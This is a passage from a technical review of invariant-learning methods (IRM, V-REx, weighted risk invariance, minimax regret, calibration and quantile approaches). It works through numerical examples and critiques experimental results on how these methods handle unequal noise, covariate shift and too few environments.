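When only σ1² changes, the WRI condition holds for every a and b, so WRI selects the same predictor as ERM. The same is true of any pure covariate shift, since L is then the same function in both environments for every predictor, even one that fits badly. WRI therefore lacks the one advantage that V-REx had at the start, which was that it could move capacity towards neglected inputs. A method that uses only the losses cannot both ignore uneven noise and correct uneven fit.

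### Tests with digit-dependent noise

Wong and colleagues built a version of Colored MNIST in which the label noise depends on the digit. They flipped the labels of 5% of the images of 0, 1, 5 and 6 (the easy digits) and 25% of the images of the other digits. In one set-up, every environment has the same mix of digits. In the other, 65% of the easy-digit images go to the first training environment, 5% to the second and the rest to the test environment. The three environments are equally large and the ten digits are about equally common, so easy digits make up roughly 78% of the first environment and 6% of the second.

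They first calculated the penalties on a simplified version with two features, digit and colour, comparing a rule that uses only the digit with one that uses only the colour. The penalties below are in thousandths.

| Penalty | Same mix: digit | Same mix: colour | Different mixes: digit | Different mixes: colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 0.0 | 5.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| WRI | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

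As in the calculation with easy and hard images, V-REx penalises the invariant rule more than the spurious one when the mixes differ. It also penalises the invariant rule more than a rule that combines digit and colour.

They then trained networks on the images, with five random starts for each method. The table shows test accuracy in percent, with standard errors.

| Method | Same mix | Different mixes |
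|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8 ± 2.3 | 51.1 ± 0.9 |
| IRM | 67.2 ± 2.7 | 61.3 ± 4.7 |
| V-REx | 67.4 ± 2.3 | 58.2 ± 2.3 |
| WRI | 75.1 ± 2.9 | 74.7 ± 3.8 |

V-REx loses nine points when the mixes differ, which is consistent with the penalties. IRM loses six, but that is about the statistical uncertainty, so the experiment is weak evidence that covariate shift hurts IRM. WRI scores the same in both set-ups, though a perfect shape classifier would get about 82% or 83%. WRI also leads by eight points when the mixes are the same. V-REx doesn't penalise the invariant rule in that case either, so some of WRI's lead must have another cause.

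A larger simulation also casts doubt on whether WRI's advantage comes from handling covariate shift. Wong and colleagues used ten invariant and ten spurious features, five classes and four training environments, and gradually moved the environments' invariant features apart. WRI's lead over the next best method shrinks from 3.4 points with no shift to 0.4, and at the largest distance V-REx is ahead by 0.7. If the lead came from handling the shift, it should grow with the distance. The standard errors are one to three points, so the trend is uncertain, but there is no sign of a growing advantage.

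### Why IRM may need more data

In theory, IRM should handle digit-dependent noise, since the distribution of the label given the digit is the same in both environments. Wong and colleagues attribute its poor results to slow convergence. They tested a two-dimensional example with a large shift in the invariant feature. As they increased the amount of training data, IRM kept producing a spurious classifier, while WRI quickly reached an invariant one.

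They attribute this to IRMv1 squaring one average gradient per environment. If a predictor violates invariance only in a small region of the inputs, averaging over the rest of the data dilutes the violation, so it takes many examples to distinguish it from chance. To examine this, they moved two environments apart in the invariant direction and searched for classifiers that used the spurious feature slightly and had nearly the lowest average risk. The smallest IRM penalty among these classifiers varied greatly with the distance between environments, while the smallest WRI penalty varied less. This makes it harder to choose a single value of λ for IRM, because the same reliance on a spurious feature can produce a large penalty in one dataset and a small one in another.

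The example does not prove that more data would have been enough. Wong and colleagues describe IRM as certain to succeed with unlimited data, but they trained with IRMv1, which has weaker guarantees than the constraint it replaces.

### Limits of the weighting

WRI requires the density of the invariant features in each environment, but nobody knows at the outset which features are invariant. Wong and colleagues therefore alternate between updating a model of each environment's feature density with the predictor fixed and updating the predictor with the densities fixed. In a simple case with normally distributed features, this procedure started from the density of all the features and still produced a predictor that ignored the spurious one. They offer no guarantee that it works in general.

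The density models can also make the penalty useless. A constant density turns WRI into V-REx. If a representation's values never overlap between environments, its weights are zero everywhere, so it receives no penalty even if it is entirely spurious. Such a representation would also satisfy the IRM constraint automatically. Wong and colleagues add a term to the objective that favours densities that cover the data. They also restrict the densities to a fixed range, because the size of the penalty otherwise varies too much for a sensible choice of λ.

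Wong and colleagues tested the learned densities by using them to tell ordinary digits from digits flipped into shapes that never occur in training. On their measure, where a perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5, the densities scored 0.595, compared with 0.565 for the confidence of the IRM classifier. The densities therefore carry some information about unfamiliar shapes, but not much.

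The accuracies also depend on information that a user would not have. Wong and colleagues chose every method's settings using a validation set from the test environment, reasoning that validation data from the training environments would favour models suited to those environments. This is a reasonable way to compare the accuracy each method can reach, but it does not show that anyone could reach it without labelled examples from the new environment. On standard real-image datasets, the methods they compared scored similarly.

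WRI does not help with noise that differs between environments, because weighting the inputs cannot correct for a difference that exists at every input. In the example of Arjovsky and colleagues, σ1² and σY² are 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second, while σ2² is 1 in both. The causal predictor's weighted risks are 0.73 and 1.46, so the second is still twice the first. The anti-causal predictor's weighted risk is 0.073 in both environments. WRI therefore selects the anti-causal predictor at every λ, as V-REx does.

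### Mixed shifts

Two papers from 2026 deal with datasets in which several kinds of shift occur together. *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) considers training sets in which a spurious feature nearly always predicts the label correctly and only a few examples contradict it. Averaging over an environment hides these examples, so a second network learns to put more weight on examples the predictor handles poorly. The weights within each environment sum to one, and a further term penalises concentrating the weight on very few examples.

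The method uses the same weights in the prediction loss and in an IRM-style penalty. Wang and colleagues compared this with weighting only the prediction loss. In their hardest simulation, the spurious feature agrees with the label in 99.9% and 90% of training examples but at most 20% of test examples, and the features are also much noisier at test. Accuracy on the worst group was 68.4% with shared weights and 60.5% when only the prediction loss was weighted.

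Another of their experiments suggests that emphasising difficult examples added little. In the same simulation, they made the term that discourages concentrated weights so strong that all examples had almost equal weight, and accuracy was 69.0%. The version that weights only the prediction loss put 68% of its weight on 5% of the examples, which may be why it did so badly.

They also retested V-REx and WRI, this time choosing the settings without data from the test environment. WRI did not beat V-REx on any of the three tasks where they ran both.

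| Task | V-REx | WRI |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with mixed shifts | 42.4 | 26.0 |
| Colored MNIST | 97.2 | 96.7 |
| Smiling faces, with gender as the spurious cue | 70.8 | 70.1 |

The figures are test accuracies in percent, averaged over five runs. Two of the differences are small, and V-REx's result in the simulation varies by more than 20 points between runs. Wang and colleagues ran WRI on fixed, pre-computed features, which may have lowered its accuracy. None of the tasks isolates noise that varies across inputs, and their Colored MNIST must lack the usual 25% label noise, given accuracies of 97%. The retest suggests that WRI's large lead in the original experiments does not carry over to other kinds of data, but it is not evidence against the argument for WRI.

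In the other paper, *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026) observe that many methods allow the appearance of each class to change between environments but assume that each class's frequency stays the same. They prove that the risk in a new environment is at most the risk in the training environments plus two terms. The first is the change in each class's frequency multiplied by the training risk for that class, summed over classes. The second measures how far the features of each class have moved.

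The first term captures the same effect as easy and hard inputs, but with classes in place of images. If one class has an error rate of 0.1 and the other 0.4, and their shares change from 80% and 20% to 20% and 80%, the term is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.30. The risk actually increases by 0.18, because the bound adds the 0.06 from the easy class's falling share instead of subtracting it. A model's risk can therefore change even if its features are perfectly stable within each class, and V-REx would treat the change as a sign of a spurious feature.

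Yeom and colleagues respond by reducing the loss on every class and aligning the features of each class across environments, without requiring equal risks. Their theory gives limited support to the alignment step. They bound how far the features move by the alignment loss plus two other quantities, one of which is the diameter of the whole feature space. Since features cannot move further than this diameter, the bound would hold even if alignment had no effect.

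## Corrections for unequal noise

Weighted risk invariance corrects for environments with different mixes of inputs, but not for noise that differs between environments at every input. A more direct correction is to subtract a baseline r_e from each environment's risk, representing error that no model could avoid there, and to require only that the remainders be equal. The V-REx objective then becomes

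average risk + λ Var(R_1 − r_1, …, R_m − r_m).

The difficulty lies in choosing the baselines.

### Which baseline makes equality fair

In the example of Arjovsky and colleagues, σ1² and σY² are both equal to s, which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, and σ2² is 1. The risk of the predictor aX1 + bX2 is then

R = s·q + b², where q = (a + b − 1)² + (1 − b)².

The remainders are equal if 10q = r_2 − r_1, so only the difference between the two baselines matters. It fixes q, and the average risk is 15q + b². At large λ, V-REx therefore selects the smallest weight on X2 that this value of q allows:

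- if q is at most 1, a = √q and b = 1 − √q;
- if q is above 1, b = 0 and a = 1 ± √(q − 1).

The table below applies this to no baseline and to three possible ones.

| Baseline | Its values | Remainders, causal predictor | Remainders, X2 alone | Selected at large λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 0 | 10 and 20 | 1 and 1 | X2 |
| Variance of Y | 20 and 40 | −10 and −20 | −19 and −39 | 0 or 2·X1 |
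| Best risk using all features | 0.91 and 0.95 | 9.1 and 19.0 | 0.09 and 0.05 | 0.07X1 + 0.93X2 |
| Irreducible error given X1 | 10 and 20 | 0 and 0 | −9 and −19 | X1 |

The variance of Y is the easiest baseline to calculate, and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* tried it. This variance is the error of always predicting the mean, so subtracting it from a predictor's error leaves minus the variance that the predictor explains. The causal predictor explains 10 units in the first environment and 20 in the second, so it is penalised for the difference. In this example, only predictors that explain no variance have the same remainder in both environments. The best of them are the zero predictor and 2·X1, whose coefficient is too large by 1.

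Both predictors have a squared error of 1 in the weight on X1. This is close to the error of 0.77 on the causes in the paper's simulations where the noise in Y varied and there was no hidden common cause. In the same simulations, the error on the effects was 1.04, but the calculation predicts zero. One possible reason is that the penalty barely distinguishes the candidates. Giving X2 a weight of 1 raises the average risk only from 30 to 31, so training could easily stop at such a predictor.

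The baseline also worsened V-REx's results in the simulations it had handled well, where the noise in the effects varied. Errors rose from below 0.01 to 0.82 and 0.92 on the causes and to 1.42 and 1.11 on the effects. The noise in Y was constant in these simulations, so the baseline can have mattered only because the variance of the causes changed. If σ1² and σ2² rise together in the two-feature model while σY² stays fixed, subtracting the variance of Y makes V-REx select X2 alone, which gives an error of 1 on both weights. The simulations used more features and other weights, so their errors match this only roughly.

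Arjovsky and colleagues discuss the same baseline in a worst-case objective, which minimises the largest remainder instead of making the remainders equal. They prove that, under technical conditions, the solution for any fixed baselines is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks, with non-negative weights. In the example, subtracting the variance of Y lowers the weight on X2 only from 20/21 to 10/11, the lowest value that any such average gives.

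The second baseline is the lowest risk that a predictor using all the features can reach in that environment. Subtracting it from a predictor's risk gives the regret. This removes noise that affects every predictor equally, but X2 contains NY, so a predictor that uses X2 can predict most of the noise in Y. The baseline therefore stays close to 1 in both environments, and the causal predictor still appears to do much worse in the second.

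Subtracting the third baseline, the irreducible error given the causes, recovers the causal predictor, but calculating it requires knowing that X1 is the cause. If someone mistook X2 for the cause and subtracted the irreducible error given X2, V-REx would select 0.05X1 + 0.95X2, which would seem to confirm that X2 is the cause.

Even with the correct baseline, small errors in the estimated difference between the noise levels change the predictor. If the estimate is 11 instead of 10, the selected coefficient on X1 is 0.68 or 1.32. If it is 9, the predictor is 0.95X1 + 0.05X2. Repeated measurements of Y could show how much of the noise is measurement error, but not how much comes from unmeasured causes.

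### Regret

IRM avoids this circularity by using a baseline that depends on the candidate, namely the lowest risk that any classifier on the same representation could reach. For X1, this baseline is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second, so the causal predictor has no regret. IRMv1 allows only rescaling, and under squared error the best rescaling lowers the risk by

(dR/dw)² / (4E[f(X)²]),

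so the IRMv1 penalty is this regret multiplied by 4E[f(X)²].

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, instead compare a predictor with the best one in the whole permitted class. Their method, minimax regret optimisation, minimises

max_e [R_e(f) − min_g R_e(g)],

where g ranges over the same class as f. In place of even noise, it assumes that some predictor is close to the best in every environment. If X1 were the only feature available, the causal predictor would have zero regret however much σY² varied.

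They illustrate the advantage over worst-case risk by estimating a mean. In one environment the outcome is always 0.1, and in the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The only permitted estimates are 0.3 and 0.6.

| Estimate | Risk, constant outcome | Risk, random outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimising the largest risk selects 0.6, because the noisy environment has the largest risk. Minimising the largest regret selects 0.3, which performs close to the best option in every environment.

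Regret can also be the wrong criterion. In another of their examples, one predictor has a risk of 0.5 in the first environment and 0.9 in the second, while another has slightly more than 0.5 in the first and 0.4 in the second. A third predictor, with risks of 0 and 1, sets the baseline for regret in the first environment. Minimax regret selects the first predictor because its risk is slightly lower in the first environment, even though the second predictor's risk is far lower in the other.

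Agarwal and Zhang prove bounds for the method over a finite set of distributions, each a known reweighting of the training distribution with no weight above B. With n examples and bounded losses, the largest regret exceeds the lowest achievable value by an amount that shrinks in proportion to B/√n. For squared error and a convex class of predictors, if some predictor has no regret on any of the distributions, the largest regret shrinks in proportion to B/n. They also construct a case in which the worst-case risk cannot approach its optimum that fast. Regret can shrink faster because it depends on differences between losses, which fluctuate less than the losses themselves.

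But these guarantees do not make the method ignore spurious features. Agarwal and Zhang prove that its solution also minimises a weighted average of risks with nonnegative weights. In the example of Arjovsky and colleagues, the method and the equal-regret version of V-REx both select the predictor 0.07X1 + 0.93X2. Its largest regret in the training environments is 0.007, but its risk is 87 in a new environment where σ2² is 100 and the other variances are 10.

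They also describe IRM itself as limiting regret relative to the whole class. That interpretation would exclude the causal predictor here, whose regrets are 9.1 and 19.0, so the comparison must be restricted to classifiers on the same representation.

### Calibration in every environment

A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. Among patients to whom it gives a 90% probability of illness, for example, 90% should be ill. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, require this in each environment separately:

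E[Y | f(X) = p] = p in environment e, for every e and every prediction p that occurs there.

Requiring calibration in every environment is close to the original IRM constraint, with the prediction itself as the representation. If the frequency of illness given the prediction is the same in every environment, replacing each prediction with that frequency makes the classifier calibrated in all of them. Wald and colleagues prove that this replacement never increases the squared error. The calibration requirement is much stricter than the rescaling test in IRMv1.

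A classifier that always predicts the overall frequency of illness is also calibrated if that frequency is the same everywhere, so the method needs an ordinary loss as well. For each example, its penalty, CLOvE, subtracts the classifier's confidence from 1 if the prediction was right and from 0 if it was wrong. It multiplies these differences for pairs of examples, gives more weight to pairs with similar confidence, and averages the products within each environment. The penalty is zero only if confidence matches accuracy at every confidence level in every environment.

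They prove that a calibrated linear classifier ignores the spurious features if there are more than twice as many environments as spurious features and the environments differ enough. They assume that the features are normally distributed and that the distribution of the non-spurious features given the label is the same in every environment. They prove a similar theorem for a numerical target, but it assumes that the noise in Y has the same variance in every environment. Calibration for a numerical target applies to the predicted variance as well as the predicted mean. In the example of Arjovsky and colleagues, X1 is the correct mean in both environments, but the noise variance is 10 in one and 20 in the other, so no single predicted variance can match both.

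With yes-or-no labels, unequal noise affects the mean as well. Wald and colleagues suggest that a classifier may be using a spurious feature if cases it predicts at 90% turn out positive 85% of the time in one hospital and 95% in another. But the same pattern could arise if one hospital recorded diagnoses less carefully. In the earlier example with different rates of flipped labels, a classifier based on colour is calibrated in both environments, while no classifier based on shape is. Wald and colleagues rule this case out by assuming in their causal model that the environment has no direct effect on the label.

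They tested calibration on WILDS, a collection of real datasets with naturally different environments. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a model after ordinary training, after recalibration on validation data pooled from all environments, and after fine-tuning its last layers with CLOvE.

| Task | ERM | Pooled recalibration | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land use in satellite images, worst new region | 32.6 | 33.1 | 44.2 |
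| Tumour tissue, new hospital | 66.7 | 71.2 | 75.8 |
| Toxic comments, across demographic groups | 63.7 | 77.0 | 80.4 |

Pooled recalibration doesn't compare environments, yet it accounts for half of the improvement on tumours and most of the improvement on comments. On these two-class tasks, it can't reverse the model's ranking of any two examples, so it improves accuracy mainly by moving the threshold between the classes. The satellite images are better evidence for calibrating each environment separately.

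Calibration may also help choose between trained models. Across 300 models trained on Colored MNIST with three methods, average calibration error in the training environments correlated with test accuracy at −0.92, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty.

### Stability at one quantile

Another way to tolerate unequal noise is to require stability at only one point of the outcome's distribution, such as the median or the 90th percentile. *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments* (Fu and Jiang, 2026) assumes that Y is a linear function of its causes plus noise, and that for some chosen τ the noise is at or below zero with probability τ, for all values of the causes and in every environment. The noise may otherwise vary in spread or shape and may have heavy tails. A variable could therefore count as a cause at the 90th percentile even if it had no effect on the average.

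The method uses the quantile loss, which charges τ for each unit by which a prediction is too low and 1 − τ for each unit by which it is too high. The objective is

total quantile loss + γ Σ_j Σ_e (E_e[(I − τ)X_j])²,

where I is 1 if Y is at or below the prediction and 0 otherwise, γ sets the strength of the penalty, and j runs only over the features the predictor uses. The intercept counts as a feature that always equals 1, so using it requires the share of outcomes at or below the prediction to be τ in every environment.

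In the example of Arjovsky and colleagues, with normal noise and τ = ½, the causal predictor has no penalty because the median of Y given X1 is X1 in both environments. Any predictor that uses X2 has at least a small penalty. Once γ exceeds about 75, the causal predictor has the lowest objective, so the weight on X2 is exactly zero, whereas V-REx and IRMv1 reduce spurious weights only gradually.

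The separate condition for each feature also excludes some predictors that IRM accepts, such as −0.2X1 + X2 in the earlier example where only σY² varied. That predictor's error is uncorrelated with the prediction as a whole, but not with X1, so Fu and Jiang's penalty is above zero. The drawback is that the method has to work with named variables. It can't discover useful features in pixels, and it would fail if given a linear mixture of X1 and X2 in place of the variables themselves.

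Fu and Jiang prove that the true coefficients uniquely minimise the worst-case quantile loss over all distributions that preserve the chosen quantile and keep the size of the noise within a fixed bound. They replace the abrupt steps in the objective with a smooth approximation and bound the estimation error for finite samples. If the environments differ enough and the settings are suitable, the estimator excludes variables correlated with the noise and keeps every cause with a large enough effect. These guarantees apply to the global minimum, which may be hard to find because the objective depends on which features the predictor uses. On biological data, the method recovered known signalling pathways, and Fu and Jiang report additional effects at particular quantiles.

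The assumption fails if the noise changes the chosen quantile. At τ = 0.9 in the example, the 90th percentile of Y lies 4.1 above X1 in the first environment and 5.7 above it in the second, so no single intercept fits both. A very large γ would remove the intercept and leave only X1, which is the right cause but predicts the median instead of the 90th percentile.

### Environments as random draws

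The remaining methods assume that the training and test environments are random draws from one population. They can therefore treat differences in noise as variation that may also occur in a new environment, instead of trying to remove them.

Eastwood and colleagues minimise a high quantile of the risk across environments. With α = 0.9, for example, they minimise the value that the risk stays below in 90% of environments. The method calculates the risk in each training environment, fits a smooth distribution to these values, and lowers its α-quantile. Smoothing extends the distribution beyond the largest training risk, so the method can allow for environments somewhat worse than any in training. They prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the numbers of environments and examples grow. This proof does not require equal noise, unlike their result about recovering the causes.

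With a normal distribution of risks, the quantile is the average plus z standard deviations. In the example of Arjovsky and colleagues, this is

(15 + 5z)q + b²,

which is the risk in a single environment where σ1² and σY² are both 15 + 5z. The weight on X2 is therefore 0.94 at the median, where z = 0, and 0.96 at the 97.5% level. More caution leads to more reliance on the effect. This is sensible if new environments differ only in σ1² and σY², as the training environments do, but the quantile says nothing about an environment where σ2² is 100.

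Eastwood and colleagues tested the method on photographs from 243 training cameras and 48 new ones. With α = 0.9, the average risk on the new cameras was 0.98, compared with 1.31 for ERM, and the 90th percentile of the risk was 1.81, compared with 2.73. With α = 0.99, the worst camera's risk fell from 5.25 to 3.55. On a set of molecules, the same α reduced the worst risk from 16.0 to 7.2 and left the average nearly unchanged. The comparison with IRM on the molecules is unusable because IRM's reported quantiles are identical to its quantiles for the photographs and far too large for its reported average.

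Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, model the environment's effect on Y directly. If hospitals use different criteria for diagnosing pneumonia, no representation of an X-ray can make the diagnosis independent of the hospital, so methods that look for one will fail or discard useful information. Their model adds a random shift to the score of every example in an environment:

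expected Y = g(β·φ(x) + γ_e), with γ_e normally distributed around zero.

Here φ is a neural network, g converts the score into a mean or a probability, and γ_e is the environment's shift. Training averages the likelihood of each environment's data over the possible shifts and estimates the variance of the shifts. The shift is unknown for a new environment, so the model averages over it again. With two classes and a symmetric g, the more likely class depends only on β·φ(x).

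The goal is to minimise the risk, which is how far the predicted distribution of Y is from the true one, averaged over new environments. Slavutsky and Blei prove that this risk is the sum of three parts: the information about Y that the representation loses, the error of the predictor given the representation, and the variation between environments that no predictor could know from x. The last part is the same for every model, so unequal noise does not affect which model is best on average.

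One of their simulations shows what invariance can cost. The environment has a value E that affects Y directly, and the model observes a cause C and a noisy reading S of E:

Y = C + E + noise.

C also varies around E. If all the variances are 1, the lowest possible risk is 0.14, but a model that drops S because S depends on the environment cannot get below 0.20. Slavutsky and Blei report that their method came close to the lowest possible risk and that ERM, IRM and V-REx did considerably worse. ERM's result is surprising because pooled training should also learn the best average prediction here, given enough environments and a fitted noise variance. It may have done worse because there were too few environments or because of how it handled the variance.

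They also compared the methods on four laboratory assays, predicting whether molecules with new core structures would be active. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Assay | Random shift | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 588342 | 90.8 | 88.4 (CLOvE) |
| 686979 | 82.8 | 79.0 (ERM) |
| 504332 | 86.6 | 72.8 (CLOvE) |
| 686978 | 77.1 | 72.7 (IRM) |

The other methods varied by up to 25 points between runs. In the second and third assays, the random-shift model's accuracy did not vary to three decimal places. That could happen if it always predicted the more common class, so accuracy alone is weak evidence of a better representation. The model's predicted probabilities were also better calibrated in all four assays.

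A random shift can represent a hospital that diagnoses more patients across the board, but not one whose diagnoses are noisier. In the example with flipped labels, the log-odds given shape are twice as large in one environment as in the other, so they are stretched in both directions rather than shifted in one. In the example of Arjovsky and colleagues, Y has the same mean in both environments, so the estimated shifts are zero and the model reduces to ERM, with a weight of 0.94 on X2. Giving each environment its own noise variance would not help either, because this only reweights the training risks, which keeps the weight on X2 at 10/11 or more.

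## Too few environments, nonlinear features and the gap between IRM and IRMv1

Correcting for unequal noise stops a penalty from ruling out the invariant predictor, but it doesn't help the penalty rule out other predictors. That requires differences between the training environments, and there may be too few of these differences even when the noise level is the same in every environment.

Suppose the label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and three features have normal distributions with variance 1. The invariant feature Z has mean Y in every environment. The spurious features S1 and S2 have means 3Y and Y in the first training environment, and Y and 3Y in the second. Neither S1 nor S2 alone satisfies the IRM constraint, since the best coefficient on each is 6 in one environment and 2 in the other. But their sum has mean 4Y and variance 2 in both environments, so IRM and V-REx both allow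 it. The best predictor that uses Z and the sum is wrong 0.1% of the time in training, compared with 16% for the best predictor that uses only Z. If the spurious means change to −3Y and −Y, the predictor that uses the sum is wrong 99% of the time.

Z, the sum and Y have the same joint distribution in both training environments, so no method that compares only these environments could tell the sum from an invariant feature. A third environment could show that the sum is not invariant. For example, if S1 and S2 both had mean Y there, the best coefficient on the sum would be 2 instead of 4.

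### One environment for each spurious dimension

Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse a general version of this problem. In their model, the label Y is 1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment. Given the label, the invariant features are normally distributed with mean Yμ_c and variance σ_c², and the spurious features are normally distributed with mean Yμ_e and variance σ_e². Only μ_e and σ_e² depend on the environment e. The input is an invertible function of all these features, so a representation could in principle recover them. Each environment has unlimited data. The best predictor based on the invariant features has the same risk in every environment, as V-REx requires.

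Suppose first that the input is a linear function of the features. A representation can combine the k spurious features into one number, using a vector of weights p. That number has mean (p·μ_e)Y and variance |p|²σ_e², so the best coefficient on it is

2(p·μ_e) / (|p|²σ_e²).

The IRM constraint holds if (p·μ_e)/σ_e² is the same in every training environment. Each environment therefore adds one linear equation in the k weights of p. With m training environments whose spurious means are linearly independent, a suitable p exists whenever m ≤ k.

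The combination carries extra information about the label, so adding it to the invariant features lowers the risk. IRM therefore selects a predictor that relies on spurious features. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that when m is greater than k, apart from coincidences in the means and variances, every linear predictor that satisfies the constraint ignores the spurious features. In their linear model, IRM's solution is therefore the invariant predictor only if there are more environments than spurious dimensions.

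This count is slightly lower than the one in Theorem 9 of Arjovsky and colleagues. With 10 invariant features, 100 spurious ones and no other inputs, the newer result requires 101 environments instead of 112. The gap is much larger for images, because Theorem 9 counts input dimensions, such as pixels, while the newer result counts only the underlying spurious features. Unlike Theorem 9, the newer result also shows what goes wrong with fewer environments.

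Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor based entirely on spurious features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer training errors than the invariant predictor. In their simulations with a variance of 1, the spurious predictor kept this advantage until the number of environments reached roughly the number of spurious dimensions minus the number of invariant ones. With 100 spurious dimensions and 10 invariant ones, that is about 90 environments.

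They also trained linear predictors on data from the model, with three invariant and six spurious features. A predictor could reach 71.9% accuracy using the invariant features and 99.8% using the spurious ones. With fewer than six environments, IRM performed like ERM and failed when the spurious correlations reversed. With seven or more, it did far better under the reversal. In some runs it also found the invariant predictor with exactly six environments, contrary to the theory. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that with six environments the spurious solution is a single point, which the optimiser can easily miss. They had searched for one penalty weight and learning rate that worked in all five runs, so the experiment tests the effect of the number of environments under favourable conditions.

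### The extension to V-REx

With too few environments, V-REx also selects a spurious predictor at every λ if the spurious features have the same variance in every environment, as S1 and S2 do.

If the variance differs between environments, the predictor built for IRM no longer has equal risks. For example, if S1 and S2 have variance 4 in the second environment, with the means unchanged, the combination 11S2 − S1 has the same best coefficient in both environments. Together with Z, it gives error rates of 11% and 4%, and V-REx would penalise this difference.

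Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a different combination can fool V-REx instead. They choose p so that p·μ_e is proportional to the standard deviation σ_e, which makes the error rate the same in every environment. In the example this gives S1 + 5S2, whose sign is wrong 5.8% of the time in both environments, compared with 16% for Z.

Their proof concerns the error rate, not the cross-entropy used in training. The scores S1 + 5S2 are twice as large in the second environment, so a linear predictor would have unequal cross-entropy. A nonlinear network could make it equal by using only the sign of the score and always predicting with 94% confidence. Its cross-entropy would be 0.22 in both environments, compared with about 0.36 for the best predictor based on Z. This predictor also satisfies the IRM constraint, so unequal variances protect neither method once the predictor can be nonlinear.

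### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

With nonlinear representations, even many environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this with a predictor that behaves differently in two regions of the space of spurious features.

In high dimensions, nearly all samples from a normal distribution lie at about the same distance from its mean. With 1,000 spurious features of variance 1, that distance is about 31.6. Within a ball of radius 38.7 around each training mean, or around its negative (the mean for examples with the other label), the predictor uses only the invariant features. Elsewhere, it uses all the features with ERM's coefficients.

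The paper's bound implies that fewer than one in ten trillion training examples fall outside the balls. The predictor is identical to the invariant one on all the rest, so a user would typically need more than ten trillion training examples to see any difference.

If a new environment's spurious mean is 40 away from the centre of every ball, its samples lie about √(40² + 1,000) ≈ 51 from each centre, because they have their own spread around that mean. That is well outside the balls, so the predictor behaves like ERM on almost every test example. Distances of this size are normal in the model. If the environments' means vary with a standard deviation of 1 in each of the 1,000 dimensions, two of them are typically 45 apart.

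If p is now the share of training examples outside the balls, the IRMv1 penalty on this predictor is at most proportional to p² for given dimensions and means, whereas the reduction in risk from using the spurious features is proportional to p. For a fixed λ and a small enough p, the reduction can therefore exceed the weighted penalty. The same predictor also has a small penalty under V-REx, because its error rate can differ from the invariant predictor's by at most p in any training environment, so the variance of the error rates is at most p²/4.

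When the correlations reverse, the error rate can exceed 97%, but only if ERM's coefficients work reasonably well in every training environment and the new mean is a large enough negative combination of the training means. Exactly reversing one training environment would not cause the failure, because the reversed samples would fall inside the balls around the opposite means.

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM in the nonlinear case. In their view, it would work only if the training environments roughly covered the space of possible ones, and ERM would then do just as well. Their proof does not fully support this conclusion. It shows that a bad predictor with a low objective exists, but not that training would find it, and a gain on one example in ten trillion is no reason to expect an optimiser to reach that predictor rather than the invariant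 one. The theorem does rule out a guarantee based on the objective alone, with no limit on the complexity of the representation.

The construction also needs a region with almost no training data. Kamath and colleagues object that the environments in the example barely overlap, so a representation can memorise them. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, every combination of shape and colour occurs in both training environments, but ERM still fails at test because the colour's reliability as a predictor changes. Covering the possible inputs is therefore not enough to make ERM safe, and IRM may still help there. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* similarly argues that IRM can have an advantage over ERM only when the environments overlap substantially.

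### What the scalar penalty lets through

IRMv1 also uses a rescaling test that is weaker than the IRM constraint, a problem that adding environments does not fix. Kamath and colleagues show the consequences on the reduced Colored MNIST that Jin and colleagues use, but without the measurement noise. Shape, colour and label are each −1 or 1 in this dataset.

As before, the label disagrees with the shape 10% of the time, and with the colour 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. The average product of shape and label is then 0.8, and the average product of colour and label, c, is 0.6 or 0.5. For the predictor a·shape + b·colour under squared error, rescaling does not help if

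a² + b² + 1.6abc = 0.8a + bc.

Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves 1.6ab = b. If b = 0, the solutions are the zero predictor and the correct one, 0.8 × shape. Otherwise a = 1/1.6 = 0.625, and both equations reduce to a² + b² = 0.5, so b² = 0.109 and b = ±0.331.

The predictor 0.625 × shape + 0.331 × colour therefore has an IRMv1 penalty of zero in both environments. The table below compares it with the alternatives, using half the squared error as the loss.

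| Predictor | Colour wrong 20% | Colour wrong 25% | Colour wrong 90% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM: 0.69 × shape + 0.25 × colour | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Full IRM: 0.8 × shape | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 at very large λ: 0.625 × shape + 0.331 × colour | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Kamath and colleagues report ERM's test loss as 0.28, but the predictions they list imply 0.30. IRMv1 relies more on colour than ERM does, and its test loss is higher than either figure. As λ rises from zero, IRMv1's predictor moves gradually from ERM's to the one in the table, so a stronger penalty increases both its reliance on colour and its test loss.

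The full constraint rejects this predictor because its errors differ from one input to another. When shape and colour both indicate 1, it predicts 0.96, which is too high, since the average label is 0.95 in the first environment and 0.93 in the second. When shape indicates 1 and colour indicates −1, it predicts 0.29, which is too low, since the averages are 0.38 and 0.50. IRMv1 checks only the sum of the errors weighted by frequency and by the size of the prediction, and in that sum they cancel. Wald and colleagues' requirement that predictions be calibrated in every environment would rule out this predictor, because calibration does not allow errors at different predictions to offset each other.

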